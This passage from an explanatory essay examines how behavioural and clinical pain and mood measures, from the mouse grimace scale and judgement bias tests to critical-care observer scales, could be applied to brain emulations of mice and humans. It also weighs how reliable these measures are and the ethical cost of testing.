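Pain also shows in the face. To develop the mouse grimace scale, researchers at McGill University filmed mice for half an hour before and half an hour after injecting dilute acetic acid into their abdomens. Experts on human facial expressions compared the photographs and picked out five features, called action units:

- narrowed or tightly closed eyes
- a bulge on the bridge of the nose
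- bulging cheeks
- ears pulled back and apart
- whiskers pressed back or standing forward

Scorers rate each of the five features 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate and 2 if it is severe, then average the ratings. Seven trained scorers, who did not know which mice had received the acid, judged 72% of photographs correctly. They missed pain more often than they reported it where there was none. With high-definition video, accuracy rose above 97%.

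Several results suggest that the scale measures more than nociception. Scores rose with the dose of an irritant and fell when the mice received morphine. Morphine did not change the faces of mice that were not in pain. The team also damaged the front part of the insula, a region of cortex, in four mice. Their faces then showed less pain, but their abdomens contracted as often as before. People with insula damage can develop pain asymbolia, in which they feel pain but are not bothered by it, so the face may reflect how unpleasant the pain is. This result is promising but far from firm, because it comes from only four mice.

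The scale works best for pain that lasts between about ten minutes and several hours. Mice that flicked their tails away from heat showed no reliable pain face, and neither did mice with nerve injuries that had lasted for days. A brief touch of the hot plate might therefore leave even a living mouse's face unchanged. Sleep, grooming and illness produce some of the same features. *Mouse grimace scale*, from NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes more humane animal research, advises scoring only awake mice and watching each for a short while to avoid counting passing expressions.

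Most simulated bodies are designed for walking. A grimace requires facial muscles, soft skin, and movable ears and whiskers. The developer could leave these out and record the simulated motor neurons that would control them, even in an emulation without a body. But the accuracy figures for grimace scoring apply to photographs of real mice, and the developer would first have to learn how these motor neurons fire in mice whose faces show pain.

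### Weighing harm against reward

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes experiments in which Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and gradually raised the voltage. Crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, compared with 15 volts for those in a less attractive shell. In a later experiment, 95% of crabs in plain water left their shells, but only 41% did so when the water smelled of a predator.

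A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the risk outside. Elwood concludes that the crabs were making decisions, which is consistent with pain but does not prove it. Birch and colleagues similarly look for signs that an animal weighs threats and rewards on a common scale. Holding back a reflex is not enough, because even a sea anemone will do that when another anemone is nearby.

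For the emulated mouse, the developer could put food on the hot plate and vary both the temperature and the mouse's hunger. A living mouse should put up with more heat when it is hungrier. This evidence is easy to fake in an emulation, because a programmer can write a rule that subtracts a heat penalty from the value of food, and the resulting behaviour will look like a sensible trade-off. The developer therefore has to check that the emulated brain is weighing the heat against the food, rather than the software that chooses the body's next action.

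### Avoiding a place and seeking relief

An animal that avoids a place after the harm has stopped must have learned something. Elwood describes an experiment in which shore crabs chose between two dark shelters and received repeated shocks in one of them. From the third trial onwards, the shocked crabs were more likely than the others to switch shelters. In another experiment, crayfish still avoided a place a day after being shocked there.

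Learning does not guarantee feeling, since people seem to form simple associations unconsciously, as Birch and colleagues note. They consider some kinds of learning more closely linked to sentience, such as linking two events separated by a gap in time, or reversing a learned association when the rules change. Place avoidance is better evidence of feeling if the emulated mouse can also learn that the dangerous room has become safe and the safe one dangerous.

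Painkillers allow a more direct test. If an injured animal learns to visit a place where it receives a painkiller, and an uninjured animal does not, the injured animal is probably seeking relief. Birch and colleagues have high confidence that octopuses meet this criterion. By contrast, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports no evidence that insects or crustaceans prefer painkillers. That may only reflect a lack of research. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* notes that nobody had reported an experiment that let crabs or their relatives give themselves painkillers.

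The drug also has to work in the species being emulated. Insects have no genes for opioid receptors, on which morphine acts, according to New Atlas' *Study argues insects feel pain, raises questions around ethical farming*. An accurate fly emulation should therefore not respond to simulated morphine that works only through those receptors, even if the fly is in pain. Gabapentin may be a better choice, since *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* reports that it changes how hissing cockroaches respond to heat.

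### What the emulation must contain

Each behaviour can appear only if the emulation has the parts that produce it.

| Indicator | Parts the emulation needs | When its absence reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Nociceptors, a spinal cord or nerve cord, motor neurons and working limbs | The brain has no body |
| Oversensitivity after injury | The parts for withdrawal, plus circuits that injury can change | The wiring is fixed |
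| Licking or guarding a wound | Circuits that locate the harm, and a mouth or limb that can reach it | The mouse cannot bend far enough |
| Grimace | Facial nerves and muscles, skin, ears and whiskers | The head is a rigid shell, or the animal is a fly |
| Trading harm against reward | A competing need such as hunger, and circuits that weigh the two | The emulation is never hungry |
| Place avoidance | Senses that tell places apart, memory and synapses that change | The emulation cannot learn |
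| Seeking a painkiller | Everything place learning needs, plus the drug's receptors and their effects | Simulated morphine has no receptors to act on |

If an emulation lacks a part it needs to produce a pain behaviour, the absence of that behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against pain. For example, an emulated brain without a body cannot lick a paw, whether or not it is in pain.

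In *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested to Live Science that builders might leave pain systems out of animal emulations to prevent suffering. An emulation without nociceptors would show no pain in any hot-plate test, but it might still be afraid or in a low mood, and detecting those states requires other tests.

### When the body controller supplies the behaviour

When an emulated mouse on a simulated hot plate lifts a paw and licks it, its brain may have commanded both movements, or the body controller may have added the lick. Engineers can train a controller to imitate recordings of real animals, as Eon's team did for its fly. In recordings of mice on hot plates, a lick will often follow a lifted paw. A controller that has learned this sequence can add the lick when the brain has commanded only the lift, even if nothing in the emulated brain corresponds to a sore paw.

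A controller can also hide pain. One trained only on healthy mice never learned to limp, so it may turn a command to spare one leg into an ordinary step. One penalised for jerky movements during training may smooth out thrashing. A controller can also miss signals. Eon's controller reads only a handful of descending neurons, so a command to struggle could travel along the others and never reach the legs.

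To find out whether the brain or the controller is responsible, the developer can swap the brain's commands between runs. She starts a heated run and an unheated run from the same snapshot and records the commands that leave the brain in each. She then puts the body on a hot plate but feeds it the commands from the unheated run. If it still licks its paw, the controller is reacting to the heat on its own. She can also put the body on a cold plate and feed it the commands from the heated run. If it licks its paw now, the brain's commands were enough to start the licking, although the controller may still have completed the sequence.

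Replacing the controller with one trained only on uninjured mice may not show where the licking came from. If the licking disappears, the old controller may have produced it on its own, or the new one may be unable to produce it. A better solution is to emulate the spinal cord and let its circuits drive the muscles. Mineault calls the nerve cord in the new fly map a potential game changer for this reason, though he adds that getting a complete loop from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem. Even then, the licking is weaker evidence of pain if the builders adjust the emulation until it licks like a real mouse.

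Place avoidance is less vulnerable to these faults. The mouse only has to walk into one room or the other, and a controller that keeps no memory between sessions cannot learn to avoid the room that was hot.

### Place avoidance in the emulated mouse

The emulated mouse has reached its third stage and behaves almost normally. The developer builds a virtual cage with two rooms, one striped and one dotted, and takes a snapshot of the mouse before it has seen either room. Every copy starts from that snapshot and spends ten minutes shut in each room. The developer then opens a door between the rooms, with both floors cool, and measures how long the copy spends in each.

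The copies differ only in what happens in the striped room:

- **Heat.** The floor warms to a temperature that living mice avoid.
- **No heat.** The floor stays cool.
- **Heat with nociceptive input off.** The floor warms, but the developer blocks the signals from the nociceptors. The neurons that detect harmless warmth still work.
- **Heat with a virtual analgesic.** The floor warms while simulated morphine acts on every neuron that has opioid receptors. The drug is gone before the door opens.

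The temperature matters because animals often like mild warmth. The ants that Vorjans and colleagues studied preferred 32°C to room temperature but avoided 38°C. The design of the drug also matters, because an analgesic that merely turns down the nociceptive signals repeats the third group.

| Which copies later avoid the striped room? | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the heat group | Harm signals drove the learning and the analgesic blocked it, as expected if the heat hurt |
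| The heat and analgesic groups | Harm signals drove the learning, but the drug did not help. The opioid system may be incomplete, or the learning may not depend on pain |
| All three heated groups | The copies learned from something other than nociceptors, such as harmless warmth or a fault in the simulated floor |
| All four groups | The emulation dislikes stripes |
| None | The heat may not have bothered the emulation, or it may be unable to learn about places |

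The first pattern needs further checks. Morphine can be pleasant, which might cancel out a dislike of the room, and it might interfere with memory. A fifth group, given the drug on a cool floor, would show whether the drug alone makes the striped room attractive. To test memory, the developer can hide food in one room and see whether drugged copies remember where it was. To rule out a dislike of stripes, she can heat the dotted room for half the copies.

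Running more copies of one emulation helps less than testing more mice. Copies with the same random numbers behave identically. Changing the random numbers makes their behaviour vary, but every copy still has the same brain and the same errors. By running twenty copies, the developer can learn how reliably this emulation avoids the room, but not whether an emulation of another mouse would avoid it.

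Suppose the developer obtains the first pattern and all the checks succeed. The figures that follow are invented. Assume for now that software can feel, and that the pattern appears in 90% of emulations that find the heat painful and 30% of those that learn to avoid it without pain or for some other reason. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if she began with even odds, the chance that the heat hurt rises to 75%. If she also thinks there is only a 40% chance that software can feel at all, the overall chance is 30%, which is high enough to matter when she decides whether to heat the floor again.

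It also means the experiment may have hurt the emulation. With twenty copies in each group, the heat group alone could have twenty painful ten-minute sessions. The analgesic group could suffer as much if the drug fails, and copies that remember the heat may be frightened when the door opens. The developer should therefore run the harmless checks first. If the mouse cannot learn where food is, it probably cannot learn where the heat was either, and the heated sessions would risk suffering for no useful result. If it passes, she can expose one or two copies to the heat before deciding whether to test the rest.

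A badly tuned emulation might have injury signals running constantly, so testing for existing pain may not require a painful stimulus such as heat. A researcher could give a group of emulated mice simulated morphine in one room and nothing in another, then see which room they prefer. A second group, with nociceptive input blocked throughout, would show how attractive the drug is without those signals. If only the first group prefers the morphine room, those mice may already be in pain, which the test relieves part of the time. The comparison would miss pain that arises further inside the brain, because blocking nociceptive input would not stop it and both groups might seek the drug.

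## Tests for lasting negative mood

The place-avoidance experiment compares a heated run with an unheated run from the same snapshot, so any difference between them can be attributed to the heat. If the emulated mouse was already in a low mood when the developer saved that snapshot, it is in a low mood in both runs, and comparing them does not reveal it. Watching the mouse's behavior would not help either, because a low mood does not give it a wounded paw to lick or a particular room to avoid.

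A low mood may instead change what an animal expects, how much it enjoys a treat and whether it tries to escape a bad situation. Researchers have tests for each of these changes, most of them developed in rats. An emulation must be able to do more for these tests than for the hot-plate test.

### Judgement bias

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events as bad news. Researchers use the judgement bias test to look for the same tendency in animals. *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) traces the test to a 2004 experiment on rats. The researchers trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet when they heard one tone, and to leave the lever alone when they heard another to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. They then moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where on any given day the rats might find their cage tilted,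 their bedding damp or an unfamiliar rat in with them, or nothing might happen.

After nine days, the researchers began to play ambiguous tones, which fell between the two that the rats knew. Rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press for the food tone and for the ambiguous tones close to it. They also pressed less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Judging by its statistics, the experiment used only nine rats.

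Damp bedding can change how an animal uses the lever even though it carries no information about the tones. One explanation, in *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice*, is that an animal that has had a run of bad experiences should expect more of them, and should be cautious when it cannot tell what is coming. On this view, mood is a running summary of recent events that affects every uncertain decision.

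Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 results from 71 later studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically than animals in worse ones, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and 0.2 is small by convention. I², the share of variation between results that sampling error does not explain, was 76%.

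A developer can learn very little about one animal from an effect of this size. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and she calls an animal pessimistic if its score falls on the worse side of the midpoint between the two averages. She would call 54% of the animals in worse conditions pessimistic, and 46% of those in better ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a pessimistic result would raise the chance that an animal is in worse conditions from 50% to only 54%.

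The test may be better than this average suggests, because some of the treatments may have barely affected the animals' mood. The effect was larger when animals had to choose between two responses (0.43) than when they could respond or do nothing (0.15), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Counting only the tone or other cue with the strongest effect in the expected direction raises the figure to about 0.6, but choosing the cue after seeing the data inflates the estimate.

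Drugs that alter mood in people should provide a cleaner check of the judgement bias test, but so far they have not. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined 557 results from 20 articles and found an average effect of 0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero and an I² of 90%. Antidepressants that act on the noradrenaline system made animals more pessimistic, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effects are small in people too. *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* points out that if mood and judgement are only weakly linked in people, who can report how they feel, researchers should infer less from the test in animals.

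### Shaken bees and flies

According to the 2026 review *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, researchers have tried the test on only three invertebrates: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) taught honeybees to extend their mouthparts to one mixture of two odours and withhold them from another. They then shook half of the bees for a minute, as a honey badger might when breaking into a hive. The shaken bees were more likely to withhold their mouthparts from the second mixture and from the new mixture most like it. They responded to the first mixture as often as before, so they had not just lost their appetite. Shaking also lowered the dopamine, serotonin and octopamine in the blood of other bees.

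Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, gave fruit flies a choice between plain air and an odour. Shaking the flies made them 19 percentage points less likely to approach an ambiguous blend of odours. However, the flies approached the blend about as often as the odour that signalled sugar, so it may not have been very ambiguous to them.

Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts pessimism as evidence of anxiety in a dog must accept it in a bee. They do not claim that bees have feelings, and the argument could equally reduce confidence that the dog is anxious. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* suggests that in some species a state without conscious feeling may shift decisions. The bees also took their tests within minutes of being shaken, so the results are evidence of a brief state, not a lasting mood.

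### Separating pessimism from other faults

An unfinished emulation might respond badly to ambiguous tones because it hears poorly, has no appetite or has not learned the task. A model of the choice can separate these causes. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) applied such a model to the choices of 48 bumblebees in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*. Each bee learned that one screen colour meant strong sugar solution in one chamber and another meant weak solution in the other. The wrong chamber held water. The researchers then shook some bees, trapped others briefly under a sponge and left the rest alone. Afterwards, they showed all the bees colours between the two.

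In the model, cues run from C = 1, the colour for strong sugar, to C = 5, the colour for weak sugar, and

probability of choosing the strong-sugar chamber = F((B − C) / σ), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

B is the point on the cue scale at which the bee is equally likely to choose either chamber, and σ is the noise in its perception. Shaking lowered B from 3.38 to 2.55 and trapping lowered it to 2.68, so stressed bees needed a colour closer to the good one before they would choose the strong-sugar chamber. σ was 0.56 in every group, every bee made a choice, and a separate group of stressed bees drank as fast as unstressed ones. The experimenters knew which bees they had stressed.

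The developer can copy the design by training the emulated mouse to press the left lever at a high tone for a large drop of milk, and the right lever at a low tone for a small drop. She then plays the mouse five tones. The table gives made-up figures for how often it pressed the left lever, as a percentage of the trials on which it pressed either lever.

| State of the mouse | Tone 1 (large drop) | Tone 2 | Tone 3 | Tone 4 | Tone 5 (small drop) | Trials with no press |
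|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstressed | 99 | 95 | 73 | 27 | 5 | 2% |
| Pessimistic | 95 | 73 | 27 | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| Hears poorly | 92 | 82 | 62 | 38 | 18 | 2% |
| Poorly motivated | 99 | 95 | 73 | 27 | 5 | 40% |
| Has not finished learning | 78 | 68 | 56 | 44 | 32 | 2% |

If the developer looked only at tone 3, the mouse that hears poorly would seem slightly pessimistic, because its rate has fallen from 73% to 62%. But its rate at tone 4 has risen, which pessimism cannot explain. To find B and σ, she converts each rate p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals (B − C) / σ. For the pessimistic mouse, this value is 1.0 at tone 2 and −2.9 at tone 4. It drops by about 2 per tone, so σ is 0.5 and B is 2 + 0.5 × 1.0, or 2.5. The same steps give a σ of 1 and a B of 3.5 for the mouse that hears poorly. The unstressed mouse has the same B but a σ of 0.5, so these two mice differ only in hearing.

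The poorly motivated mouse has a normal curve and misses many trials. The last two causes of a flat curve, poor hearing and unfinished learning, look alike in a single session. More training would distinguish them, because the slow learner would improve to match the top row and the mouse with poor hearing would not.

A shifted boundary can still mean either that the mouse expects the large drop less often or that it no longer cares much about the difference between the drops. If the mouse thought both drops equally likely and equally good, a boundary of 3 would earn it the most, so indifference alone could move the boundary from 3.5 to 3 but no further. Procenko and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that their stressed bees expected strong sugar less often. The bees behaved as though the chance of strong sugar were 6%, or 18% if they no longer preferred it to weak sugar.

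This assumes that the animal chooses sensibly. An emulation with a wiring fault might favour the right lever whatever it hears, and the fitted boundary would look like pessimism. Swapping the levers for half the copies would expose the fault. The swap would not show whether a real drop in expectation comes with any feeling, because a simple program that counts recent bad events would produce the same shift.

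### Loss of pleasure in sugar

Many depressed people lose interest or pleasure in things they used to enjoy, a symptom called anhedonia. The usual test in rodents gives them two bottles, one of plain water and one of water with 1–2% sugar, as *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes. Then

sucrose preference = sugar water drunk ÷ (sugar water drunk + plain water drunk) × 100%

A mouse that drinks 4 millilitres of sugar water and 1 of plain water scores 80%. If it becomes less thirsty and drinks half as much of each, it still scores 80%. If it drinks 2 millilitres of each, it scores 50%, which means it has no preference.

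Researchers often use the test after chronic mild stress, which consists of weeks of small, unpredictable disturbances. In the classic result, stressed animals prefer sugar less than before. But Markov (2022), in *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, reports that some laboratories cannot reproduce this, and that nobody knows how the preference relates to anhedonia in patients. Many laboratories also withhold food and water before the test. Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski (2024), in *Reliability of sucrose preference testing*, warn that hunger and thirst from long deprivation confound the result, and they limited their analysis to 132 rat studies with no more than six hours of deprivation.

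Neville and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, citing evidence that depressed people prefer sugar to water as much as other people do. If so, a mouse could be in a state much like depression and still show a normal preference for sugar. The two mood tests can also give different results in the same animals. In the 2004 tone experiment, the rats in unpredictable housing drank as much sugar solution as the others, though with nine rats the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

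In an emulation, a fault in the sense of taste would lower the preference for sweetness just as a low mood would. The developer can check for such a fault by comparing the activity of the sweet-taste neurons before and after the stress. If the neurons respond the same way, the change happened deeper in the brain. This doesn't prove a loss of pleasure, because thirst and hunger also act there.

### Learned helplessness

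In 1967, Martin Seligman and his colleagues found that dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to avoid shocks they could have escaped. To find out whether the shocks or the lack of control caused this, researchers use a yoked design. One rat can end each shock by turning a wheel. A second rat, yoked to the first, receives the same shocks at the same moments, but its wheel does nothing. A third receives no shocks. Researchers later put each rat in a box where it can end a shock by crossing to the other side. The yoked rat often stays put, while the rat that had control escapes about as well as the unshocked one.

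*Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes a similar experiment in people. Some could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while others had a button that did nothing. Later, when everyone could stop the noise, those whose button had never worked did not try.

Seligman and Steven Maier originally explained these results by proposing that the yoked animal learns that nothing it does matters. They reversed this explanation in 2016, and *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the new version. In this version, prolonged unpleasant stimulation strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, which produces passivity and fear without any learning. When turning the wheel stops the stimulation, the animal detects and learns that it has control, and circuits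 in the prefrontal cortex respond to that control by quietening the dorsal raphe.

The revision changes how a developer should interpret a passive emulation. Suppose both emulated mice in the yoked experiment become passive, including the one with a working wheel. On the old theory, that mouse has failed to learn that the wheel works. On the new theory, its connection from the prefrontal cortex to the brainstem may be missing or too weak, so nothing limits its response to stress. An emulation with this fault might suffer more than a living mouse would from the same shocks. Conversely, if the serotonin neurons have no effect on their targets, the emulation may keep trying to escape however long the shocks last, and its persistence would be little evidence of how it feels.

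*Animal models of major depression* notes that some living rodents never become helpless, so a single emulation that keeps trying to escape may simply be a copy of a resilient mouse.

### Floating in the forced swim test

The forced swim test is quicker and more widely disputed. In the version described in *Prenatal and neonatal housing conditions affect anxiety-like behavior in adulthood in rats*, researchers put a rat in a cylinder of water that it can't escape and leave it there for ten minutes. The next day they put it back for five minutes and measure how long it floats without swimming or climbing. Pharmacologists introduced the test to screen antidepressants, which tend to make rats keep moving longer. Many researchers then took floating as a sign of despair.

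The rival explanation is that the rat floats to save energy because it has learned that struggling does not work. According to *Deciphering the Metabolome under Stress*, a growing number of studies support this explanation. It fits the procedure well, since the rat has already spent ten minutes in the water without escaping or drowning. Antidepressants reduce floating, but a drug can make an animal more active without relieving despair, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

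If an emulated rat floats, a developer could give copies of it other tests to see whether it has given up in general or has only learned about the cylinder. If it has given up in general, its boundary in the tone test should have moved, and it may have lost its taste for sugar. Otherwise, it should behave normally in those tests. But the other tests would then provide the evidence about its mood, and she could have skipped the swim. An emulated rat might also float because the simulated water holds it up too well or because its body controller never learned to swim.

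### What an emulation needs before it can take these tests

The emulated mouse must learn what the tones mean and whether the wheel works, so its synapses must change with use. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has fixed synapses, so it could not learn which of two odours predicts sugar. Researchers might remove the need for the emulation to learn the tones by training a living mouse on them before they preserve its brain. An emulation with fixed synapses would then already know what the tones mean, but only if the builders recovered the trained synaptic strengths as well as the wiring.

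The sugar test is an exception because it does not depend on learning, as noted in *Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression*. A model with fixed synapses could therefore drink from two bottles if it had taste, thirst and a body. But if nothing else in it changes slowly, a month of stress will have no lasting effect, and it will drink exactly as it did before. Such a model cannot show a change of mood, so a normal score has a likelihood ratio of 1.

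Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin are among the things that would have to change slowly. Shaking altered their levels in bees, most antidepressants act on them, and the revised theory of helplessness depends on the serotonin neurons of the brainstem. The emulation needs the neurons that release these chemicals and also the chemicals' slow effects on whole circuits, which the fly model lacks.

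Mood also involves the rest of the body. *Encore*, a review of animal models of depression, lists raised stress hormones, disturbed sleep and altered body weight among the effects of learned helplessness. An emulated mouse that never sleeps and has no hormones cannot show these changes, and may lack the processes that sustain a mood from day to day.

Finally, these tests require long simulations. Researchers induce learned helplessness over hours and apply mild stress, such as damp bedding, over weeks. Four weeks is about 2.4 million seconds, while each published run of the fly model covers one second. An emulation running at a tenth of real speed would need 40 weeks to simulate four weeks of mild stress.

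### Using snapshots to study mood

If the emulation meets these requirements, the developer can run a better experiment than is possible with living mice. She trains one emulated mouse on the tones and saves a snapshot. One copy then spends nine days in unpredictable housing, and another spends nine quiet days in an ordinary cage. Both copies start with the same brain and training, so earlier differences in hearing or learning cannot explain a difference in their boundaries. She repeats the comparison with different random numbers to separate the effect of the housing from ordinary variation in behaviour.

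Snapshots also help with the problem of repeated testing, which the 2026 review *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* lists among the test's difficulties. Responding to an ambiguous tone usually brings no reward, so an animal that hears enough of these tones may learn to ignore them, which looks like pessimism. The developer can save another snapshot at the end of the nine days and play each tone to a fresh copy that has never heard it.

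A mood depends on history, and restarting an emulation from a snapshot erases whatever happened after the snapshot was saved. If a team reloads the same file every morning, a low mood that takes two weeks to develop will never appear in its emulated mouse, and the team may wrongly conclude that the mouse is immune. A partial loss of history can be harder to notice. If the file stores voltages and synaptic strengths but hormones and neuromodulators return to default values, each restart may remove part of the mood and leave the memories that caused it.

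If the mouse was in a low mood when the team saved the file, every copy starts out in one. The tone test compares one condition with another, so two equally miserable copies would have the same boundary. Lagisz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what result would count as neutral. To detect the low mood, the developer would need to compare the emulation with living mice that had the same training, or see whether better conditions change its boundary.

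### The cost of making an emulation helpless

To learn whether a test detects low mood in her emulation, a developer apparently has to induce low mood in it. The harshest method is learned helplessness. An experiment with ten yoked pairs would subject twenty copies to hours of shocks that only half the copies could stop. If the copies become passive, she has probably caused the state she wanted to detect, provided that software can feel. If they do not, she cannot tell whether the emulation is incapable of low mood, is resilient, or lacks a working serotonin system.

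A kinder test would be to improve the emulation's conditions. Lagisz and colleagues found no significant difference in effect size between stressing animals and improving their conditions. The developer could leave one copy in the ordinary cage and give another nesting material, tunnels and more space. If the second copy's boundary moves towards optimism, the emulation has some of the mechanisms that produce mood, and the test can detect a change in mood. This does not prove that the test would also detect a worsening mood. The developer could check that next with a few days of damp bedding, which would risk far less harm than the shock experiment.

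She can also check the circuit behind helplessness without making the mouse helpless. She could give two copies a few mild puffs of air, let only one of them stop the puffs by turning a wheel, and record the dorsal raphe neurons in both. In a living rodent, being able to stop the puffs should make these neurons less active. If the same happens in the emulation, the mechanism that limits stress is probably working. If not, the emulation has a fault that could make the mouse more vulnerable to distress, and she should repair it before exposing any copy to prolonged stress.

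Sandberg's principle of assuming the most applies to inescapable shock as it does to the hot plate, and the shocks are hard to justify while the gentler experiments remain undone. Deleting the helpless copies afterwards would spare them further distress, but they would already have gone through the shocks.

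## Self-report and observer scales in human emulations

A human emulation might be able to say that it is miserable, whereas a mouse can only show a low mood through behavior, such as being slow to press a lever. Suppose the laboratory goes on to emulate a man who agreed to have his brain preserved after his death. The emulation's simulated hand is on a warm plate, and the developer asks whether it hurts. The answer could be wrong, because an unfinished emulation may have working speech but faulty connections to its pain circuits, or working connections but faulty speech. People with certain kinds of brain damage also sincerely make false statements about themselves.

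### Why doctors ask the patient

*Measuring pain and nociception*, a review of methods, concludes that self-report is the only reliable and valid way to assess how a person perceives pain, although there is no objective quantity to compare it with. An X-ray, for example, shows a broken bone but not how much it hurts. Researchers therefore judge other measures, such as facial expression, largely by how well they match what people say.

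The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). Its 1979 version covered experiences "described in terms of such damage" (tissue damage), which seemed to require speech. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains how a task force replaced it. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force that the old wording conflated being in pain with how anyone can tell. The 2020 definition calls pain an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. A note adds that a person or animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain.

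The definition of pain covers phantom pain in a missing limb because the experience only has to resemble one that goes with an injury. By the same wording, an emulation without a body could feel pain in a hand it does not have. In a draft of another note, the task force wrote that a person's report of pain should be "accepted as such and respected", but it kept only "respected" in the final text. A developer can therefore take a report seriously and still doubt it, as will sometimes be necessary.

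### Scales for people who cannot speak

When patients cannot report pain, hospital staff score what they can see and hear. Each of these four scales serves a different group.

| Scale | Items and scoring | Cut-off for pain | Items that need a face, breath or muscle tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT), for intensive care | Face, body movements, muscle tension, and either voice or compliance with the ventilator; 0–2 each, total 0–8 | 3 | All except body movements |
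| Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) | Breathing, negative vocal sounds, face, body language, response to comforting; 0–2 each, total 0–10 | 2 or 4 (disputed) | Breathing, vocal sounds, face |
| Neonatal Infant Pain Scale (NIPS), for newborns | Cry 0–2; face, breathing, arms, legs and arousal 0–1 each; total 0–7 | 4 | All except arousal |
| Nociception Coma Scale-Revised (NCS-R), for disorders of consciousness | Movement, voice, face; 0–3 each, total 0–9 | 2, 4 or 5 (disputed) | Voice, face and some of the movement scores |

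*Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* (Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses score the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). A relaxed face gets 0, a lowered brow 1 and a full grimace 2. To score muscle tension, the nurse bends the patient's arm and feels for resistance. In the 39 patients analysed, heart rate rose slightly when staff suctioned the mouth or airway but did not track pain, so it cannot replace these observations.

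*Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool* compared CPOT scores with self-reports in 110 patients. A score of 3 or more had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 80%. If a patient has an even chance of being in pain, a score in that range raises the chance to 78%, and a lower score reduces it only to 27%. Across studies of adults, sensitivity ranges from 67% to 93% and specificity from 46% to 90%, according to *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients*.

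The evidence for PAINAD, the dementia scale, is harder to interpret. Its makers first tested it on 19 severely impaired patients, as *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia* notes, and researchers still disagree about whether the cut-off should be 2 or 4. According to *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, a newer scale, the PAIC15, had a correlation of 0.72 with PAINAD but below 0.10 with what patients said. Two observer scales can therefore agree with each other without matching what patients report. Because dementia can make those reports unreliable, the mismatch does not show whether the scales or the reports are wrong.

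Newborns cannot report pain, so researchers check scales like NIPS by comparing scores during, for example, a heel prick and harmless handling. This tests whether a scale detects harmful procedures, which is not quite the same as detecting felt pain. The coma scale has a similar weakness. The review *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* notes that reflexes alone can produce a score of 2. A cut-off of 5, derived from scans of brain metabolism, is more specific but misses many patients who may be suffering.

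These scales can fail even in patients who are awake. Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care*, studied 75 ventilated patients who could not speak, or communicate well by gesture or writing. The patients rated their pain by looking at numbers on an eye-tracking screen, averaging about 4 out of 10. An experienced doctor scored the same patients on the Behavioral Pain Scale, which runs from 3 for no pain to 12 for the worst. The doctor's scores averaged 3.25 and did not correlate with the patients' ratings. A calm face was therefore poor evidence that these patients were comfortable, though they were resting, and the scale may do better during painful procedures.

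In an emulation, missing parts also limit the score. If the emulated man can move his limbs but has no face, lungs or muscle tone, he can score on only one CPOT item. His highest possible total is 2, which is below the cut-off, so the scale would never detect his pain, however severe. Patients with severe spasticity have the same problem, because staff can rely only on the face item of the coma scale, which is worth at most 3 points. A developer could lower the cut-off, but would then need new accuracy figures for the shortened scale.

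### When sincere reports are wrong

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. His explanation, that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, was a confabulation, meaning a false account that the speaker believes.

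An emulation could confabulate if its builders failed to trace some of the fibres between the two halves of the brain. A heat signal from the left hand goes mainly to the right half. The hand might clench in pain while the emulation explained that it was stretching its fingers. The developer could ask the emulation to point with its left hand to a face on a pain scale, since the right half controls that hand and may be able to answer without words.

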